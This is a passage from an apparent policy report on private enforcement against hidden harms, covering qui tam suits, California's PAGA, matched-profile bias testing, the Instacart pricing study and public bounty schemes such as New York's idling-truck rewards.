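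To win, the manager or the government must show it is more likely than not that the chain knowingly made false claims. The chain then owes up to three times the $10 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) reports that the person who sued receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25% to 30% if it didn't. On a $30 million recovery, the manager would get $4.5 million to $7.5 million with the government's help, or $7.5 million to $9 million without it. She might wait years for the money, since the median health care suit takes 2.6 years from filing to closure.

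The manager has lost nothing herself, so the concrete-injury rule applied in *TransUnion* would seem to bar her from suing in federal court. But in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the False Claims Act assigns part of the government's claim to the relator, who can then sue based on the government's injury. A qui tam suit can therefore go ahead even if no patient ever learns of the fraud, though the government and the relator share the recovery and patients receive none of it.

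In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act reached a record $6.8 billion, including $5.3 billion from qui tam suits. About $5.7 billion of the total involved health care. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from the whistleblower advocacy group TAF Coalition, lists $2.29 billion from suits that the government had declined to join. But the year's totals include a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen Pharmaceuticals that is still on appeal, according to TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The government had declined that case, so it probably makes up about 70% of the $2.29 billion, which weakens the figure as evidence that relators can win cases officials pass over.

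### When a relator will sue

Leder-Luis models the decision that a relator and her lawyer make together. Let π be their chance of winning, s the relator's share, R the amount recovered and C what the suit costs them, including damage to the relator's career. If they care only about the average result, they sue when

πsR > C.

With a 40% chance of winning, a 20% share and a $30 million recovery, the billing manager and her lawyer expect $2.4 million. If the case costs them $1 million, they will sue. If the chain had overcharged by only $2 million, they would expect $480,000 and would not sue.

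The public interest depends on other things too. In a simplified version of Leder-Luis's formula, a suit is worth bringing when

π[(1 − s)R + D] + G > C + K.

Here D is the similar future fraud that a successful suit prevents, G is the other fraud that companies give up because they fear similar suits, and K is the cost of the case to the defendant and the government. (The full formula also counts effects on patients' health and lets a dollar of public money be worth more than a dollar.) The relator receives nothing for D or G and doesn't bear K.

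Relators will therefore ignore some valuable cases. If a laboratory has just begun to overcharge Medicare by $100,000 a year, triple damages after the first year are $300,000, and a relator's 30% share is at most $90,000, leaving aside the penalties for each claim. Few lawyers would take the case, even though stopping the laboratory now could save $2 million over 20 years. Relators will also bring some cases of little public value, such as a suit over a large fraud that ended on its own and that nobody is likely to repeat. Leder-Luis suggests basing relators' pay partly on the savings that follow their suits.

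The same mismatch would affect AI rules. Stopping an unlawful hiring tool in its first week would prevent the most harm, but a share of the damages so far would be worth very little. Relators might therefore wait for the damages to grow. The False Claims Act discourages this by letting only the first relator to file pursue a given fraud.

### Evidence that the suits reduce fraud

Leder-Luis also measured D for some of the largest Medicare cases. Using Justice Department press releases from 1994 to 2014, Leder-Luis identified 54 groups of lawsuits with similar allegations. The study covers the four that had settlements above $100 million and that Leder-Luis could trace in Medicare's payment records. Those four include suits against hundreds of hospitals and other health care providers.

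The difficulty is estimating what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. Leder-Luis used synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of spending that the lawsuits didn't affect. In three cases the mixture came from other kinds of medical spending, and in the fourth from hospitals in states where no hospital faced such a suit. The weights make the mixture follow the suspect spending as closely as possible before the first lawsuit, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, so few other kinds of spending grow the same way at the same time. The study therefore also allowed matches with spending that grew similarly in other years.

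| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated their costs to get extra payments meant for very expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.90 |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Hospitals admitted patients for a spine procedure that didn't need an overnight stay | $214 million | $281 million | $1.30 |
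| Hospitals admitted emergency patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.10 |

In total, $1.9 billion in settlements prevented about $18.9 billion in spending. The four ratios average 6.8 but vary widely. The result for Botox was negative because regulators approved the drug for migraines about two months after the settlement, making much of the disputed use legitimate.

The first case accounts for 92% of the total saving. The other three saved about $1.46 billion and settled for $987 million, or roughly $1.50 saved per dollar of settlement. Medicare also tightened the rules for those extra payments in 2003, less than a year after the first suit, which may explain some of the fall in spending. The suit may have helped bring about the new rules, but regulators can close a loophole without a private suit.

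The estimated saving also depends on how fast spending would have grown. The four cases saved $5.56 billion if spending would have stayed flat, or $13.7 billion if it would have kept rising in a straight line. An estimate that removes month-to-month changes common to all the spending gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements, and none includes savings after five years or savings from other kinds of fraud that companies may have abandoned.

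The government's costs were small by comparison. Leder-Luis estimates that the government spent less than $108.5 million on health care qui tam suits in 2018, when relators filed about 445 of them. A separate analysis of the spine procedure found no evidence that the lawsuits harmed patients.

But these are some of the biggest successes, and only 36% of the health care suits in Leder-Luis's data recovered any money. More importantly, the study measures what these suits achieved under the existing system and does not compare the United States with a country that has no False Claims Act. Without relators, the government might have found some of the same frauds itself, or hospitals might have committed more of them.

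New York provides some evidence of what such a law does. In 2010 the state extended its own False Claims Act to cover tax fraud. *Study Finds Immense Deterrence Effect from Tax Whistleblower Law* (Schweller, 2024) reports that, according to a study in *Management Science*, this raised state tax revenue by 7.7%, or $281 million a year. Those figures imply a base of about $3.6 billion, far less than New York collects in all taxes, so the percentage presumably refers to taxes on companies. Aruhn Venkat, one of the study's researchers, said the law deterred tax avoidance even without publicity about particular cases. In one large case, the phone company Sprint paid $330 million in 2018, and the whistleblower received $62.7 million.

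Larger rewards also seem to bring in better cases. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that period, three appeals court decisions made suing more lucrative in only some parts of the country. The affected courts then received 6.9% more suits. Government investigations became 36.5% longer, and the shares of suits that the government joined and that ended in settlement both rose by about 3%. This suggests that the extra suits were not mostly worthless, since the government would have dismissed worthless suits quickly. Relators were also no less likely to report the problem inside the company first.

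Dey and colleagues then compared relators with similar colleagues at the same companies. Relators' incomes were up to 8.6% lower in the long term, a loss of about $6,500 a year. They could expect an average award of roughly $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses, but most relators receive nothing. More than a third of the employees said in their lawsuits that their company had fired them.

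### Does the cost of suing keep out weak claims?

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argued in *Noise Reduction* (2014) that qui tam has an advantage over awards for tips. Sending a tip costs almost nothing, so an agency receives many bad ones and must spend time sorting them. A lawsuit is expensive, and the person bringing it usually has some idea of how good the evidence is. People with weak evidence are therefore likely to decide not to sue.

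For example, a suit that costs $100,000 and would bring the relator a $1 million share is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 10%. That would deter someone with a vague suspicion and a 2% chance, but an accountant who has seen false invoices might still sue. The number of filings fits this argument, since the SEC received more than 20 times as many tips in fiscal year 2025 as relators filed suits under the False Claims Act.

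The number of suits has grown quickly. Relators filed a record 980 in fiscal year 2024 and 1,297 in 2025. According to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, they filed over 780 more in about the first seven months of fiscal year 2026, a pace of more than 1,300 a year. Since the start of fiscal year 2024, over 45% of the suits have come from data miners, who search public records for signs of fraud and usually have no inside knowledge. A data miner might notice that a company with five employees received a pandemic loan meant for a company with fifty. If data miners filed 45% of the 2025 suits, they filed about 580 and everyone else filed about 710.

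AI makes this work much cheaper. If it reduced the cost of the suit in the example from $100,000 to $15,000, even a 2% chance of winning would be worth taking, because the expected share is $20,000. *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Paul Perkins, a former official who helped oversee the Justice Department's policy on these suits, attributes their growth partly to whistleblowers' use of AI and data analysis. In *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026), defence lawyer Scott Marrah describes allegations that would once have filled a paragraph but now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations.

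It is less clear that the new suits are bad. The Justice Department reports about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic loans and similar relief, worth more than $850 million. More than three-quarters came from cases the department started itself, from which it infers that data miners' suits succeed less often. That is plausible, because officials can see loan records that the public can't. But comparing success rates also requires knowing how many cases each side brought, and many of the miners' suits may still be under investigation.

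Most of the complaints in Bantz's article come from lawyers who defend companies, and some of the problems they describe have little to do with relators. In one of Marrah's cases, the government itself misread the data and sent his client a subpoena. Still, a well-funded data miner could continue a weak case after the government declined it, and the defendant would have to pay to defend itself. A defendant that wins usually can't recover those costs, since the law firm Eimer Stahl points out that it can recover its legal fees only if the claim was clearly frivolous, vexatious or harassing.

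The surge weakens Casey and Niblett's argument mainly for data miners. An insider usually knows whether an invoice was false, so even a cheap lawsuit gives some indication of its merit. A data miner knows only that a number looks odd, and may know no more than the government about why. When suing is cheap and the relator has no private knowledge, a qui tam suit differs little from a tip.

Officials then have to screen out weak suits that cost used to deter. The Justice Department has invited data miners to explain their methods and will give priority to those whose signals reliably correlate with fraud. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate says in *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* that the aim is to work with the "strongest and most effective partners". For suits over federal benefits, the department has also promised a faster initial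 review, after which it will decide whether to let the relator proceed, investigate further or seek dismissal.

### Government control over private suits

The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom studied this oversight in a 2013 article, *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*. In theory, an agency with power over private suits can block bad ones, help good ones and save its own staff for other work. It is hard to tell from outcomes how well the Justice Department does this. Suits that the government joins usually recover money, and most of the others don't. Officials may be good at recognising strong cases, or their help may make the cases strong. Some good suits probably fail only because the government stayed out.

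The government can also end a suit over the relator's objection. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported breaches of the trial's rules to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia fired her the same day. In January 2021 she filed a False Claims Act suit, in which she eventually alleged that Pfizer had obtained emergency authorisation with manipulated data. The government declined to join, and Jackson continued alone.

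After a court dismissed Jackson's claims and then let her revise them, the government intervened to have the case dismissed. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for evidence. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, which did not require anyone to decide whether her allegations were true. Willett wrote that the Act "deputizes private citizens to litigate on the Government's behalf", but that the government keeps control of the claims. The decision follows *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court case that gave the government wide freedom to dismiss qui tam suits.

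The government is dismissing qui tam suits more often. It used to dismiss about six a year but had dismissed 25 under the current administration by January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026). That is only about 2% of the number filed in a year. According to Claims Journal, the Justice Department has since revised its guidelines to encourage more dismissals, including in cases it had earlier declined to join, and to let defendants request them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the 1986 reform, worries that this will discourage people with strong cases from suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grassley Asks DOJ to Explain Unwanted False Claims Act Suits* (2026).

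Government control helps limit the number of weak suits, but it also makes qui tam unreliable when the government doesn't want a law enforced. A relator might prove that an AI developer lied about its tests and still lose the case because officials thought the lawsuit would delay a model they wanted to buy.

### Constitutional doubts

Qui tam suits may also be unconstitutional. Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Critics say that private people who enforce federal law take some of this power from the president, who neither appoints them nor can dismiss them. In *Polansky*, Justice Clarence Thomas saw "substantial arguments that the qui tam device is inconsistent with Article II", and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the court should consider them, according to Morrison Foerster's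 *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

In 2024, a Florida judge acted on these doubts in a case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of submitting false diagnosis codes to Medicare. The judge ruled that the qui tam provisions were invalid because relators are officers of the United States, and the Constitution requires the government to appoint such officers formally.

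On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously reversed this ruling. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that an officer must hold a continuing position, while a relator's role ends with a single case. The relator's only pay is a single share of the proceeds if the case succeeds. The court didn't decide whether relators exercise so much executive power that the president must have more control over them, and sent that question back to the Florida judge. Another appeals court has a case that raises similar issues, and Morgan Lewis expects the Supreme Court to take them up soon.

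The government's power to dismiss suits helps answer this objection, because it is harder to argue that relators have taken over the president's job when officials have more control. But that control also makes relators less useful as a check on officials who don't enforce the law. The objection doesn't apply to state laws, because Article II covers only the federal government. If the Supreme Court struck down the federal qui tam provision, New York's tax provision would survive, and so would a qui tam provision in a state AI law, unless it violated the state's constitution.

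### AI cases that the False Claims Act can reach

The False Claims Act applies to AI only when public money is involved. It could cover a developer that wins a federal contract by lying about a model's safety tests, or a hospital whose software adds false diagnoses to Medicare bills. The lie must also be material, meaning it was capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. Most hidden harms from AI don't meet these conditions. OkCupid didn't bill the government for the photos it allegedly shared, and a private employer that secretly scores applicants usually isn't claiming federal money either.

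Federal contractors are a partial exception, because they often have to certify that they obey discrimination law. The Trump administration has used the Act against companies whose diversity policies it considers discriminatory. In September 2026 the consulting company Accenture agreed to pay $25 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to resolve allegations that it had considered race and sex in hiring and promotion, Claims Journal reports. The same theory could apply to a contractor that knowingly used hiring software that discriminated against women or Black applicants. But a settlement doesn't establish that courts would accept the theory, and a contractor that had never tested its software could argue that it didn't know the software discriminated.

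### California's experience with labour law

California already allows something close to qui tam for violations other than fraud. Its Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), in force since 2004, lets employees sue over breaches of labour law for civil penalties that previously only the state could collect. Legislators passed it because the state had too few investigators. An employee notifies the employer and the state labour agency, and if the agency doesn't take up the case within about two months, the employee can sue on behalf of the state and other affected workers.

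The usual penalty is $100 per worker for each pay period. At an employer with 1,000 workers who are paid every two weeks, a year of violations can cost $2.6 million, even if each worker lost only a few dollars. Penalties of that size give lawyers a financial reason to bring such cases. Until 2024, the state received 75% of the penalties and the workers 25%. The state's share in 2019 was about $88 million, according to the UCLA Labor Center.

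The amount of money is a poor measure of the quality of the cases, which the state hardly checked in the early years. California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2016 that the labour agency had investigated fewer than 1% of the notices it received. After the agency gained staff to review settlements, it gave a failing or barely passing grade to 75% of the 1,546 it examined over two years, because the lawyers had not fully protected the workers or the state. Lawyers could settle quickly for a good fee and a small penalty, and an employer would happily agree. The state lost out because a settlement generally prevents it from seeking further penalties for the same violations.

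Business groups proposed a 2024 ballot measure to replace PAGA, but withdrew it when legislators agreed to a reform. Workers now receive 35% of the penalties. An employer pays at most 15% of the normal penalty if it took all reasonable steps to comply, such as auditing its payroll and training supervisors, before it received a notice. It pays at most 30% if it takes such steps within 60 days after the notice. In the example above, the maximum would fall from $2.6 million to $390,000 in the first case and $780,000 in the second.

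The lower caps give employers a reason to look for their own violations. But if careful employers are also less likely to be sued, the two advantages together may reward precautions too much, as in Craswell's factory example. The cap for employers that act only after a notice is harder to defend, because an employer with a 10% chance of receiving a notice could do nothing unless one arrived and expect to pay 3% of the normal penalty.

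More important for undiscovered harm, employees can now generally sue only over the types of violation they personally suffered. Before the reform, a warehouse worker who noticed missing overtime pay could also sue over other violations that affected only office staff. The change reduces speculative claims, but it makes PAGA much less useful when the people affected don't know about a violation. PAGA also covers only people the company has employed, so an applicant rejected by software can't use it.

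### What a qui tam provision for AI would need

An AI law could let relators sue even when the government has lost no money. In 2010 a federal appeals court allowed a relator to sue over false patent markings, reasoning that breaking the law in itself injured the United States. Writing a provision that relators would use for the right cases is harder.

The violation has to be clear. A court can decide fairly easily whether an employer sent a required notice, commissioned an audit or reported a test result truthfully. If the law instead required "reasonable care" against bias, relators could sue over almost any tool with unequal results, and many employers would settle to avoid the expense of a trial. Regulators could enforce the vaguer duties themselves. A missing notice or audit matters less than discrimination itself, but a relator who proves that an employer hid its tool also gives rejected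 applicants the information they need to bring their own claims.

The potential payout also has to be large enough to make a suit worthwhile. The table applies the relator's rule to the penalties in three existing laws, none of which lets private people sue for those penalties. It assumes a 30% share and a cost of $500,000, which is probably low for a suit against a leading AI developer.

| Penalty | Relator's share | Chance of winning needed to break even |
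|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation: $1 million | $300,000 | Never worthwhile |
| New York's RAISE Act, one later violation: $3 million | $900,000 | 56% |
| New York City, 250 days of unlawful use: $375,000 | $112,500 | Never worthwhile |
| New York City, 100,000 missing notices: $37.5 million | $11.25 million | 4.4% |

Adding a qui tam provision to SB 53 would achieve little unless the penalties rose as well. For the missing notices, the penalties are so large that even a 4.4% chance of winning justifies a suit, so lawyers might file many weak ones. A legislature could give relators a smaller share of very large penalties. For small penalties, it could create a fund that pays relators' legal costs and a fixed reward when they win. The fund should also pay for officials to review complaints and settlements, since PAGA showed the problems with letting private lawyers sue in a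 state's name without supervision.

Finally, relators must be able to get evidence before they sue. Under the False Claims Act, a complaint has to describe the fraud in detail, and courts dismiss those that don't. An engineer who saw a developer skip a test can meet this standard. A rejected applicant knows that no notice came but not whether the employer used AI, and a data miner needs records to analyze. If employers in New York City had to state in a public register whether they had decided the hiring law covers them, which tool they used, and how much weight they gave its score, a data miner could compare the entries with the vendor's customer list and the audits employers have posted. An employer that lied in the register would have made a specific false statement, and recruiters who use the tool every day could prove it was false.

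## Testers, researchers and public bounties

Testers create new records by using a service and writing down what happens, whereas data miners can work only with records that already exist.

### Comparing matched profiles

Suppose a campaign group thinks that an employer's screening software marks women down. The group writes 200 realistic applications and submits each one twice, changing only the name from a woman's to a man's. The software advances 80 of the applications with men's names and 60 of those with women's names, an impact ratio of 0.75.

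The group looks at the pairs to find out whether chance could explain the gap. In 45 pairs both applicants advanced, and in 105 neither did. In the other 50, the software advanced only the man in 35 and only the woman in 15. If the name made no difference, each of these 50 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. With only 20 pairs in total instead of 200, the group might see the man preferred four times and the woman once, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 38% of the time.

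This method detects a response to the name, but it can miss indirect discrimination. For example, software that rejects anyone with a long employment gap gives both applicants in a pair the same result, because their employment histories match. The group could send pairs that differ only in the gap and then look up how many men and women have such gaps. But it would need the employer's records to measure the effect on real applicants.

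Testers who make enough comparisons will also find differences that are due to chance. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents invented identities, 20 for each racial, gender or political group, and asked them to choose between two actions in everyday situations. They found statistically significant differences between the groups' choices in 506 situations. But when a situation showed no difference, they could generate a replacement up to three times, and they did not adjust their significance tests for the extra attempts. As they acknowledge, the 506 situations don't show how common bias is. A tester who plans to accuse a company should repeat a promising test with new profiles and rely on the second result.

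### The Instacart price test

In September 2025, three US non-profit organisations used real shoppers to test the grocery delivery company Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at Safeway and Target stores. In each test, volunteers opened the same store on Instacart at the same time, added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts and took screenshots without buying anything. They chose store pickup or entered the store's own address, so delivery distance could not affect the prices. Of the 437 people who submitted data, 193 provided complete and correct files.

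About 74% of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. The largest difference was 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of the shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. The whole basket there cost between $114.34 and $123.93. None of the shoppers could have learned this from their own screen, and Instacart told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment."

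Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the differences could cost a household about $1,200 a year. That figure is based on a 7% difference in basket totals, roughly the gap between the highest and lowest, so a household would lose that much only if it always got the highest prices.

The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned prices to customers at random and used no personal data. The five tests averaged fewer than 40 usable responses each, so they could have missed a small bias. The study showed that people were unknowingly paying different prices, but not that Instacart had discriminated or broken any law.

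Even so, the response was fast. The organisations published their findings on December 9, and Fortune (2025) reported on December 22 that Instacart was ending the programme. Instacart would still let its partners test discounts and promotions, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart how it was complying with a new state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices.

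Bad publicity can hurt a company that sells groceries to the public, but it would probably have less effect on a hiring-software vendor, whose customers are employers. Timing also affects what volunteers can find. Instacart said its tests of Target prices had already ended by the time it replied to the researchers, so volunteers who started a few months later might have found nothing at those stores.

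### Are algorithms easier to test than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that discrimination law can cope with algorithms and does not need replacing, contrary to what many legal scholars think. They focus on disparate impact, the US rule that a practice can be unlawful if it excludes a protected group at a higher rate without a good reason, even if nobody intended it to.

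Human decisions are hard to challenge under this rule. A manager may judge two identical CVs differently before and after lunch, and nobody can rerun the decision. The person suing must also identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a class action covering about 1.5 million women failed partly because thousands of managers made their own pay and promotion decisions.

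An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and investigators can run it again with one detail changed. Even when a language model's answers vary, they follow a stable pattern over many runs. Kim and Eisler add that an algorithm is a single process, while a manager's decision reflects a mixture of moods, habits and office culture. In *Mobley*, the court described Workday's system as a "unified policy", which the Wal-Mart plaintiffs could not identify in their case.

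These properties also help at later stages of a case. An employer has to show that the practice is necessary for the job, which is difficult if its own engineers can't explain the model. The person suing can then propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as removing one input, and measure the difference it makes, which isn't possible when the decision was based on a manager's intuition.

If algorithms are so easy to test, successful lawsuits should be common. Kim and Eisler attribute their rarity to the information that applicants lack, and propose three reforms to provide it:

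- **Tester standing** would let people who test an algorithm sue over what they find.
- **Outcome reporting** would require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their decisions by race, sex and other protected characteristics. US employers above a certain size already report the make-up of their workforce in this way.
- **Audit rights** would let regulators demand the overall results of an algorithm without its source code.

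The argument is convincing for a fixed model that investigators can run as often as they like, but weaker for many systems in use. A vendor may update its software every few weeks, so a test in March may not describe the version that rejected someone in June. Investigators would need the company to keep old versions, along with the settings each employer chose. Workday has argued that many of its customers never switched on the disputed features, which would make the "unified policy" less uniform than it looked.

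Personalisation also makes testing harder, because a new account with no purchase history may see prices that no regular customer sees. Real volunteers have real purchase histories, but no two differ only in race or age. Testers can spend several weeks building matching histories on fake accounts before comparing them, but this gives the company more time to detect the fakes.

Kim and Eisler may also be too confident in the law itself. They report that in June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion on the constitutionality of disparate impact in employment law, and that the administration indicated it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims. Private plaintiffs and states can still bring them, and a later administration could reverse the policy. But better evidence won't help much if courts reject the disparate impact rule. Kim and Eisler also warn that correcting a biased algorithm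 may require a company to take race into account, which the Supreme Court increasingly restricts.

### Who can sue over a test

The main precedent for tester standing is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). Havens Realty had falsely told a Black tester that no apartments were available, while telling a white tester about vacancies. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she did not intend to rent, because the lie violated her right under the Fair Housing Act to truthful information about available housing.

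The *Havens* precedent may not cover every kind of AI test. An invented applicant has no rights, so a real person or organisation has to claim an injury, and federal courts have become stricter since 1982 about which injuries count. A landlord's chatbot lying to a real tester about vacancies closely resembles the facts of *Havens*, but a job application from someone who doesn't exist is less similar, because the main federal employment law gives no equivalent right to truthful information about vacancies. In 2023 the Supreme Court took up a case about a tester of hotel websites but dismissed it as moot, without deciding whether such testers can sue.

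Regulators and, where state law allows it, state courts can still act on a tester's results.

### Legal protection and access for researchers

Testing often requires breaking a website's terms of service, which commonly ban fake accounts and automated data collection. Kim and Eisler cite *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court found that creating fictitious profiles for an audit did not violate the main US computer crime law. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren* supports that view by limiting the law to people who obtain information that is off limits to them.

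Companies can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising through a browser extension that volunteers installed. In 2024 several hundred people signed an open letter asking AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. A law could provide the same protection without depending on promises from the companies being tested. It would need conditions, such as a ban on collecting other people's private data, because a criminal could also claim to be doing research.

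Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes, and researchers usually give them time, often 90 days, to fix a hole before making it public. Many of their reporting programmes exclude problems such as biased answers. A flaw in one AI model may also appear in other developers' models, so a report to one company can leave the others unaware. If only the company receives the report, it can fix a violation quietly and never face a penalty. Sending a copy to a regulator would prevent this.

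The European Union has gone furthest in giving researchers a right to data. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers who meet certain conditions can study public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data. They need to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a broad risk such as harm to minors or to fundamental rights. A national regulator reviews each application for internal data and passes approved requests to the platform.

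In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such access too burdensome. But the right to data applies only to the largest platforms, so it would not help someone who wanted to study an ordinary employer's hiring tool.

### Software that checks for the customer

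A shopper won't spend an hour investigating a $3 overcharge, but software could do it at almost no cost. A browser extension could record and compare the prices its users see. If 1,000 people looked at the same flight within five minutes and 200 saw a price $40 higher than the rest did, the extension could warn those 200 and keep the evidence. An AI shopping agent could also reload a page without the customer's personal data to see whether the price changed, or check a subscription's terms for charges that break a rule.

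Companies can block such tools. An app called Block Party let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive message, until Twitter ended the free access the app depended on. Amazon has gone to court over AI agents that shop on its site. Blocking is sometimes reasonable, since automated visits can overload a website or expose customers' accounts, but a company can also block tools to stop customers from comparing prices.

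California's privacy law offers one way around this by letting people obtain their own data in a form that other software can read. They could then pass it to a service that compares data from many customers. But the service would hold a great deal of sensitive information and might sell it. The browser extension in Kim's examples shows that software used to monitor companies also needs oversight.

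### Too much enforcement?

A public bounty, a reward open to anyone who proves a violation, would give strangers a reason to run these tests. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a radical version in which private enforcers who caught offenders would keep the whole fine. Landes and Posner showed in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that this can produce too much enforcement.

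The state sets a high fine so that it can deter violations while catching only a few, but a high fine also attracts more enforcement when private enforcers keep the money. Suppose a violation does $2,000 of harm and the state wants to catch 2% of violators and fine them $100,000 each. If catching one costs $5,000, an enforcer who keeps the fine makes a $95,000 profit. That profit attracts other enforcers, who pursue harder cases until catching a violator costs $100,000 on average and the profit is gone. If they are catching 10% of violators by then, they are spending an average of $10,000 per violation, caught or not, when each does $2,000 of harm.

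In the Landes and Posner model, a higher fine increases the chance of being caught under private enforcement, whereas the best public policy would usually reduce that chance as the fine rises. But the model compares private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and Landes and Posner say this doesn't settle whether private enforcers are worse than real agencies. For AI harms that almost nobody is looking for, some extra enforcement would probably be an improvement.

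Paying enforcers less than the full fine makes bribery attractive. If the fine is $100,000 and the bounty is $25,000, the violator and the enforcer both gain from a secret payment of $60,000. Bribery works poorly when anyone can bring the case, because the violator would have to pay off the next enforcer too. It is therefore safer to reward a price test that any shopper can repeat than a leaked document that only one person holds.

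Violators might also claim the bounty themselves. In Landes and Posner's example, a thief steals $10 and faces a 1% chance of a $1,000 fine, so his expected cost is $10. If the thief can always report himself just before someone else does and collect the fine as his reward, he only has to return the $10, and his expected cost falls to 10 cents. Barring violators from collecting bounties helps, but a company could have a friendly outsider make the claim.

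The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more complete system, called fine-insured bounties, in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* on Overcoming Bias. Competing bounty hunters would replace police and prosecutors, and nearly every crime would carry a fine. Everyone would have to buy insurance that could pay these fines, so insurers would have a reason to monitor their customers, charge risky ones more or refuse to let them do certain things.

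In Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine by the multiplier rule and adds the cost of enforcement. Overcoming Bias' *Expand Bounty Hunting* suggests keeping bounties close to fines and raising them over time, so that easy cases cost little to solve and hard ones eventually become worth pursuing. Hunters might wait for a higher bounty, at the risk of losing the case to a rival. That risk is small for a hunter who has the only evidence, and a hidden harm could continue while the hunter waits.

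Hanson designed the system for crime, but compulsory insurance would also cover large fines that a small AI company couldn't pay. An insurer that expected to pay $6 million for a biased hiring tool would probably want to test it first. But the insurer would need to estimate how often hunters would find violations, and nobody has that figure for AI. Hanson also leaves open how far hunters could invade people's privacy to collect evidence. One commenter objected that adding a profit motive to an unjust legal system would multiply the injustice, which is a good reason to begin with rules that are clear and widely accepted.

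### New York's reward for reporting idling trucks

New York City has tried public bounties on a large scale. City law bans most vehicles from idling for more than three minutes. Anyone can film a commercial truck or bus that breaks this rule and send the video to the Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). Fines range from $350 to $2,000. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of the Citizens Air Complaint Program (CACP)* (2024), the complainant receives 25% of the fine if DEP brings the case, or 50% if the complainant brings it.

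At the lowest fine, a successful video earns the person who submitted it $87.50. In one early year, 12,267 videos earned $724,000, according to Overdrive. WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts* reports that submissions rose from 49,000 in 2022 to 124,000 in 2024 and that the highest earner has made $895,737. The city received another 62,680 complaints in less than five months of 2026, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026).

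Most of the evidence is good. City tribunals upheld 95% of the cases DEP brought in 2023, and the more recent figure is 90%. NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023* counts 72,053 summonses that year, including some from ordinary complaints, and about $38 million in penalties. In the same city, Local Law 144 produced two complaints in two years. The reward clearly persuaded people to look, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because anyone can see and hear an idling truck.

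The effect on idling is less certain. One participant told The Midtown Gazette (2024) that UPS and FedEx had stopped idling, and the head of a local pedestrian group said there was much less of it in her neighbourhood. The armoured car company Loomis agreed to switch to electric vehicles after 420 complaints, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Calls out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023). The rising number of complaints could reflect more people filming, more idling or both, so an annual count of idling vehicles on randomly chosen streets would be a better measure.

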